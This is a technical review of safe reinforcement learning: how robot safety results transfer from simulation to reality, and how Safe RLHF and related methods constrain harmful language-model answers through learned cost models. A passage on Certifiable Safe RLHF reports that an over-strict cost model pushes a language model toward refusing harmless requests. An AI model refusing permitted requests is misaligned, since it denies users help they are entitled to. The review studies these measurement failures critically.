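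The best remedy for programming mistakes is a proof that a separate program can check. For the small ReLU network, the verifier would record the split at 0 and the bound for each half. The checker would confirm that the halves cover the region and that each bound follows from the network's weights. It would not need the code that chose the split, so it could be much shorter than the verifier and easier to inspect. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the technique is tied to particular tools. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Under that rule, ACT would have had to supply 200 proofs that anyone could check.

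## Does safety shown in a simulator carry over to the real system?

A safety result proved for a model or tested in a simulator can be correct there and still not hold for the real system. The real robot may move differently from the simulated one, its sensors may give wrong readings, or the cost function may leave out some of the harm the designer wants to prevent.

### When the robot's mass or friction changes

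In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) trained policies to explore Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks while staying within a cost limit. They then tested each policy in simulation with 64 combinations of robot mass and friction, using eight values of each, from half to one and a half times the original.

To prepare them for such changes, some policies were trained with random noise mixed into the robot's actions. At a noise weight of 0.29, each action was 71 percent the policy's choice and 29 percent noise. The table shows the expected cost in the worst of the 64 combinations, with the average over all of them in brackets.

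| Task | Cost limit | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805 (317) | 3 (0.1) |
| Five hazards in changing places | 8 | 863 (269) | 96 (18) |
| Eight hazards and eight vases in changing places | 25 | 537 (89) | 859 (168) |

Training with noise made the policy safe in every combination of mass and friction in the first task. In the second task, it cut the worst cost by about 90 percent, but the remaining cost was still 12 times the limit. In the third, the policy trained with noise did worse than the one trained without it. Each entry comes from a single batch of policies, so Zubia and colleagues draw no conclusion about which noise level works best. The results do show that a policy's cost can rise far above its limit when only mass and friction change.

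Zubia and colleagues also prove that a policy stays safe after transfer if it is safe under all physics within a certain distance of the training physics. To use the theorem, a designer has to know how far the real physics could be from the training physics. The paper has no general formula for how much noise covers a given distance.

The researchers designed these policies as guides for a second agent, which learns to reach a goal in the new physics. The guide takes over for the rest of an episode after the first unsafe step. With a heavy robot and low friction, an agent with a robust guide had almost no excess cost from the start of training. But one policy that was safe on its own was a very poor guide in the worst conditions, so a safety result for a policy does not automatically apply to other uses of it.

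### Comparing simulated and real robots

Domain randomization is the usual way to prepare a policy for a real robot. The agent trains in many simulators with different physics, and its average cost over all of them must stay within the limit. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, point out that this average can be lower than the cost on the real robot. They prove a bound of the form

$$C_{\text{real}}\le C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D ,$$

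where $C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{sim}}$ are expected discounted costs, $D$ is the average distance between the simulated and real next states, and $L$ measures how quickly future cost changes with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=10$ and $D=0.01$, the real cost could be 9.9 higher than the simulated one.

Measuring $D$ requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR instead runs each action in several simulators and adds a penalty to the cost when their predictions disagree. This keeps the agent away from situations where small differences in physics matter. The safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, such as a loose wheel, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be too small.

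As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five real trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR also performed better on the car, because its slower policies overshot the target less often. Five or ten trials are enough to detect a large difference in average cost, but too few to estimate the rate of rare accidents well.

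In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a larger hardware test of VIA, their method for limiting tail cost. The robot had to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Collisions rose from 1.7 percent in simulation to 8.0 percent in 500 real trials, and the success rate fell from 98.3 to 90.0 percent. They attribute the lower success rate to factors including sensor noise and motor delays. They also simulated a TurtleBot3 but deployed the policy on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the simulated rate is based on only ten fixed routes per training run.

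A simulator may be more useful for choosing between policies than these numbers suggest. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies for a robot arm in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs per policy in each setting. The policies had learned from demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, but they face the same problem of transfer. For the share of runs that were both successful and safe, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. Simulation also ranked the three policies correctly on this measure every time.

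The correlation between simulated and real violation rates was only 0.09, so simulation did not predict how often violations would happen, though some of the same accidents happened in both, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer. Part of the discrepancy may come from the measurements. With 30 runs, a violation rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and software judged the simulated runs while a human operator judged the real ones. Even so, a designer who needs violations to stay below a certain rate can't rely on a simulated rate alone.

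### Testing a new policy with an old policy's data

Testing an unproven policy on the real system can cause the accidents the test is meant to rule out. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method called Dejavu that avoids this but requires a policy that already runs safely on the real system. The new policy trains in simulation, and Dejavu estimates its cost on the real system by applying importance weights to the old policy's episodes, as Seldonian algorithms do.

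Earlier tests of this kind fix the amount of data in advance. Dejavu can check the result after every batch of episodes and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It does this by betting that the new policy is safe. Let $m$ be the cost limit and $Y_i$ the weighted cost of episode $i$, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by

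$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the policy's expected cost is above the limit, the bets lose on average, and the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. A test with a 5 percent error rate therefore approves the policy when the capital reaches 20. If $m$ is 0.25, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and every episode has a weighted cost of 0.05, the capital grows by 10 percent per episode and reaches 20 after 32 episodes.

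A company that keeps updating its robots will run many such tests, and their error rates add up, so Dejavu divides one total error rate among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, and the total never exceeds the permitted rate however many tests follow. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data or fail the test, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

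The guarantee requires bounded importance weights, independent episodes and a real environment that doesn't change. It also covers only expected discounted cost, so a policy with rare episodes of very high cost could still pass.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 training runs each. They used a second simulator in place of the real system and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within the permitted rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods. CPO, which trained directly in the second simulator, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the safety limit. SPiDR was also safe, but the researchers had to tune its penalty for each environment.

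### Disturbed sensor readings

A robot can also become unsafe when its sensor readings are wrong, even if its body behaves as expected. Researchers have trained agents against an opponent that disturbs their sensors. Zubia and colleagues cite *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), as an example.

He and colleagues checked VIA's finished policies for small sensor errors. For each state along a route, a verifier calculated the range of speeds and turns the network could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions from this range for one control interval and rated the state safe if none led to a collision. They note that the verifier proves the range of actions, but the collision check is only a test and does not prove that the robot stays safe over time.

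In simulation, the check and average cost ranked the methods differently. RCPO, a rival to VIA, had the lowest average cost of the constrained methods (1.17 versus VIA's 1.52), but it had fewer states rated safe (97.4 versus 99.1 percent) and more collisions (4.0 versus 1.7 percent). The differences in cost and collisions are small relative to the variation between training runs.

On the real robot, 99.2 percent of states were rated safe, almost the same as in simulation, although the collision rate was nearly five times as high. The rating probably stayed stable because it is insensitive to collisions, though He and colleagues interpret its stability as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins. A robot that crashes at the end of a trip spends most of the trip in places where its next action cannot hit anything. Even in the real trials that ended in a collision, 91 percent of states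 were rated safe.

A change in what a camera sees can be harder to describe as a small error. Peng and colleagues changed the target object's appearance, the background or the wording of the instruction, but kept the safety rules the same. Each policy had its own weakness. One lost nearly all its safe successes when given a reworded instruction, while another did worst with a new background or a different-looking target.

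The violation rate alone would have been misleading, because a robot that can't do the task may do nothing and so break no safety rule. Before any training on the benchmark's tasks, the policies had no violation in 78 to 83 percent of runs. But they broke a safety rule in 30 to 54 percent of the runs in which they touched an object.

### When the cost function misses the harm

Accurate physics and perfect sensors do not help if the cost function measures the wrong thing. In response to this criticism, Ray and colleagues suggest learning the cost function from human data. They conjecture that safety rules are easier to learn when they are separate from the reward.

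Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show how a learned cost can go wrong. In their setting, people compare pairs of episodes and also label each episode safe or unsafe. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives each episode $\tau$ a learned cost $\hat C(\tau)$ and predicts that people will prefer episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

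$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)}} .$$

A gap of 5 between the learned costs gives a probability above 99 percent. Training therefore does little to widen the gap further, whether the worse episode has a true cost of 30 or 1,000. The model learns which episodes are worse, but a limit on expected cost also depends on how much worse they are.

Suppose a policy has a true cost of 0 in 90 of every 100 episodes and 300 in the other 10. Its average cost is 30, which exceeds a limit of 25. The learned model uses a limit of 0 and might assign a cost of −1 to each safe episode and 1 to each unsafe one. These costs classify every episode correctly, but their average is −0.8, so the policy counts as safe under the learned model.

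Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" that pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above a margin instead of just above 0. They compared it with the standard preference model and with PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost. The table shows the average true cost over five training runs.

| Task | Limit | True cost known | Standard preference model | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
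| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |

With the standard model, the true cost was 20 to 35 percent over the limit on the three navigation tasks. Because the policies' costs had levelled off, Li and colleagues infer that the policies satisfied their learned constraints. If so, the learned constraints allowed policies that broke the real ones. Learned costs can also be too strict. Another preference-based method, RLSF, had a true cost of only 4.26 on the Button task, but its return was negative.

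PbCRL met the limit on all six tasks, which is good evidence that the dead zone helps. The theory behind it is weaker. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, but this doesn't make the average learned cost correct. In the example above, the ten unsafe episodes would need a learned cost above 9 before the model rejected the policy.

PbCRL adjusts the margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. In the example, both shares are already 10 percent, so the adjustment would change nothing. The method also assumes that the people giving feedback make no mistakes.

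### Does the model cover what the real system has done?

Formal methods need a different kind of check, because a proof covers only what its model allows. Conformance testing looks for gaps in the model by comparing it with recordings of the real system. For each recorded state $s_i$, action $a_i$ and next state $s_i'$, the tester checks that

$$s_i'\in F(s_i,a_i),$$

where $F(s_i,a_i)$ is the set of next states that the model allows.

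Suppose a drone's safety filter uses a model in which wind moves the drone by at most 10 centimetres between two checks. If a flight log contains a movement of 12 centimetres between checks, the model does not conform to the recording, and any proof based on the model may be invalid. The designer can widen the model to allow larger gusts, but the filter then has to keep the drone further from obstacles.

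A log with no mismatches is evidence for the model, but not proof. If 300 independent flights all stay within the model's limits, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of similar flights would go outside them. The tester should count flights, not time steps, because one gust affects many steps in a row. Flights by a slow, careful policy also provide little evidence about a faster one, which may reach speeds at which the model is wrong.

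### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

A designer who wants to deploy a policy may have test results, a proof, a conformance check and a list of known hazards. An assurance case, or safety case, connects them to the claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", for a given application and environment, and divides the work into six stages, from defining the safety requirements to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the guidance to a pedestrian emergency braking system for cars.

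Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt this guidance to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. They write that safety standards have traditionally failed to address machine learning, and cite an analysis that proposed changes to the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 to accommodate it. In AMLAS-RL, plans for training, internal tests and verification replace the fixed data sets of ordinary machine learning. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see during development.

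The paper demonstrates the process on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 percent of missions. The verification team ran 500 random missions, then 250 that started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
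|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random test but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the planning stage. The result supports the process, because the independent team found a weakness that the developers' 1,000 random trials had missed.

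The example also shows how an assurance case can support a claim with the wrong evidence. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the team checked the average across missions. If the system had spent no time there on half of the missions and 31 steps on the other half, the average would be 15.5, but half of the missions would have broken the requirement.

The evidence on reaching the goal is also inconclusive. A measured success rate of 60.8 percent over 500 missions is compatible with a true rate of about 57 percent, and a measured rate of 57.6 percent over 250 missions is compatible with a true rate above 60 percent. The collision result is stronger, because even for random starts the 95 percent upper bound on the collision rate is about 7 percent.

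The team also used model checking, based on transition probabilities from 5,000 further trials. The printed formulas appear to swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. This is probably a printing error, because the reported results make sense only with the labels swapped back. But a model checker would verify a wrong formula as rigorously as a correct one, so an assurance case needs someone to compare each formula with the requirement it is meant to represent.

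All of this evidence comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a simulator that Imrie and colleagues assume models the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, for which the assurance case would also have to justify that assumption.

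## What does a satisfied constraint show for a language model?

Researchers who apply constrained reinforcement learning to language models usually train a second model to predict how harmful each answer is, and set a limit on the average of its predictions. They do this because no program can count harmful answers with the same certainty as a simulator can count the steps a robot spends in a hazard zone.

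### How Safe RLHF works

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, and each answer is an episode.

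A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both helpful and harmful, so a single score mixes two qualities that can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated them. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model to score harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below 0.

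Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d .$$

Here $C(x,y)$ is the predicted cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average covers a chosen set of prompts and the model's answers to them. During training, the Lagrangian update raises the penalty for harm while the average is above the limit.

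"Safe RLHF" describes three rounds of training that turned a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, into Beaver-v1, v2 and then v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the training set. Human evaluators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. They also found Beaver-v3 more helpful.

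The human labels are better evidence of safety than the satisfied constraint, because people judged the answers directly. But the team assembled the evaluation prompts itself, partly from the same searches that supplied training prompts. The training also covered only single replies, not longer conversations.

### What a low average can hide

In the robot benchmarks, cost is never negative, so an average of 0 means no violations. In Safe RLHF, harmless answers have negative costs that can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

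The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 100 sensitive prompts have an average cost of 2, adding 100 cooking questions with a cost of −5 each lowers the average to −1.5 without making any answer safer.

Errors in the cost model matter even more. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 50 of every 100 prompts, and the cost model misses one harmful answer in five. The cost model assigns a cost of 5 to the 40 harmful answers it recognises and −5 to the other 60 answers. The average cost is −1, so the language model meets a limit of 0 before any safety training.

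The developer now lowers the limit to −4. Training can meet this limit by cutting the recognised harmful answers from 40 to 10, but the constraint doesn't push it to remove the 10 that the cost model misses. The true share of harmful answers is then 20 percent, twice the share the cost model detects. Even if training removes every recognised harmful answer, 10 percent of all answers are still harmful. The cost model missed a fifth of the harmful answers before training and now misses all of them, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

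This example is plausible. Dai and colleagues' final cost model classified 85.83 percent of test answers correctly, and their crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about 67 percent of the time.

### What other researchers found

Peng and colleagues compared the released Beaver-v1 with their own method, RePO, which penalises only positive costs so that safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. They evaluated answers to one set of prompts with Dai and colleagues' cost model and answers to another set with GPT-4.

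| Model | Answers rated safe by the cost model | Answers rated safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Beaver-v1 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Beaver-v1's average cost was −12.50, far below 0, yet GPT-4 rated almost half of its answers unsafe. The prompts differed and GPT-4 may have been stricter, so the gap between the columns does not measure the cost model's error. Alpaca-7B's score also dropped sharply. The test does not contradict the 2.45 percent result, which was for Beaver-v3, but it shows that the safety rate depends heavily on the judge and the prompts. Peng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their test was not neutral.

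A cost model can also be too strict. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared the cost model's ratings of Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts with human verdicts. The cost model rated 94 answers safe, but people confirmed that at least 714 were. It rejected at least 628 safe answers. Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words, even in answers that refuse to help.

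On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the cost model scored 0.07 out of 1, while human verdicts on the same answers scored 0.89. The low score may have a technical cause, such as a mismatched cutoff, because the cost model did much better on its original test data. If the cost model is this strict, the constraint pushes the language model towards refusing harmless requests, which reduces helpfulness but is less dangerous than missing harm.

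Later studies still use Safe RLHF's reward and cost models to score new methods. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, uses them alongside comparisons by GPT-5.1. Studies that rely on the same cost model share its errors.

### Adding a high-confidence test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. During training, the method, HC-RLHF, adds a margin to the average predicted cost to make the model more likely to pass the test. It then runs the finished model on a separate set of prompts and calculates

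$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average predicted cost of the $m$ answers, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It returns the model only if $U$ is at most the cost limit. The accompanying theorem says that the method returns a model whose true average predicted cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$.

The test protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, which is usually a small source of error. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is about 0.2. The margin doesn't account for errors in the cost model, which could easily be larger. More test prompts would shrink the margin without correcting those errors.

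In 30 trials with a small language model, HC-RLHF returned no model that exceeded the limit. The formula for tests without failures gives a 95 percent upper bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate, just under the permitted 10 percent. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent, and the same cost model judged the results. In a separate comparison with one trial at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

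GPT-4's comparisons provide some evidence that does not depend on the cost model. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. The difference favours HC-RLHF but is only borderline significant. The comparisons also don't show how many answers were harmful.

A limit of 0 is also harder to interpret in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to place safe answers below 0 and unsafe ones above. The standard preference model depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would not change its predictions. Meeting a limit of 0 therefore has no fixed connection to what people would label safe.

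Like other Seldonian guarantees, this one assumes that conditions stay the same after deployment. The paper acknowledges that harmful requests may become more common or users may phrase them differently.

### Limiting the worst answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of predicted costs. Their method, RAD, compares the trained model with the model it started from:

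$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa .$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of answers does not exceed, $w$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Putting all the weight on the worst answers gives a version that targets tail cost (CVaR).

This constraint measures only improvements, not deteriorations. Suppose the worst 10 percent of answers all cost 10 at the start and the rest cost −10. After training, half of the worst answers cost −10 and the other half cost 30. The improved half falls by 20, which averages to 10 over the tail and satisfies $\kappa=10$, but the other half rises by 20, so the tail cost is still 10. Chittepu and colleagues write that improvement is guaranteed only if such deteriorations disappear, and that they typically approach zero as training converges.

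Each version was trained with three seeds. The cost model rated 55 percent of the starting model's answers safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 97 percent for the tail-cost version. The tail-cost version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail cost, which its constraint was meant to reduce.

The tail-cost version's advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that neither method used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged it less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6 percent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 percent. These figures varied by about 7 percentage points between seeds, so the comparison was close to a tie. A version that weights all costs but emphasises the highest ones did better, with less harmful responses than Safe RLHF on 28.0 percent of prompts and more harmful ones on 19.9 percent.

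*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to preserve safety while a model learns a new task from data that includes harmful examples. This is supervised training, not reinforcement learning. The constraint allows at most 5 percent of a set of safe example answers to become noticeably less likely than before.

The method kept the rate of harmful answers close to its level before training, which was often high. After training with the method on a sentiment task, a version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 77.6 percent of harmful test prompts, compared with 78.6 percent before that training and 91.0 percent after training without protection. Satisfying the constraint therefore supports the claim that training did little further damage to safety, but not that the model is safe.

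Other recent work offers stronger guarantees about parts of the process. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies settings for a guardrail that checks text as the model writes it. The true safety risk stays below the certified bound with a chosen probability, and the method divides the permitted error among the settings it tests. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that its algorithms converge without fitting a reward model, and covers continuing conversations instead of single replies. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also covers the temporary policies that a method runs to collect feedback during training. Learning directly from human feedback avoids the errors of a learned scoring model, but people must still recognise harm.

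### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "fetch a cup", and output robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model with constrained reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA gives each safety cost its own budget and creates situations to provoke unsafe behaviour. Its costs come from explicit safety conditions, so they measure physical events more directly than a model that predicts whether text is harmful.

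*SafeVLA* reports 83.58 percent lower violation costs and 3.85 percent better task performance. Zhang and colleagues also claim "strong safety assurance" and the ability to handle extreme failures. A large percentage reduction does not show that a robot meets its limit. If the average cost started at 200, the same reduction would leave it at about 33, still above a limit of 25. The average also gives little information about extreme failures.

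*ShieldVLA* (2026), a later method for the same kind of model, tracks the smallest safety margin during a run instead of adding up violations, so one dangerous moment counts even if the rest of the run is safe. It learns to predict this margin from experience, without a model of the robot's dynamics, so the prediction can be wrong.

*VLSA* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that constrained training alone does not stop a robot from taking an unsafe action once it is in use. It adds a safety layer that checks actions at run time, much like the safety filters for simpler robots, and this layer also depends on accurate sensing.

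*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids accidents with real robots during training by training the policy in a learned model of the world, which predicts both what will happen and its safety cost. But this method has the same main weakness as Safe RLHF. If the world model fails to predict that a cup will fall and break, the robot can meet its cost limit in the model and still break the real cup.
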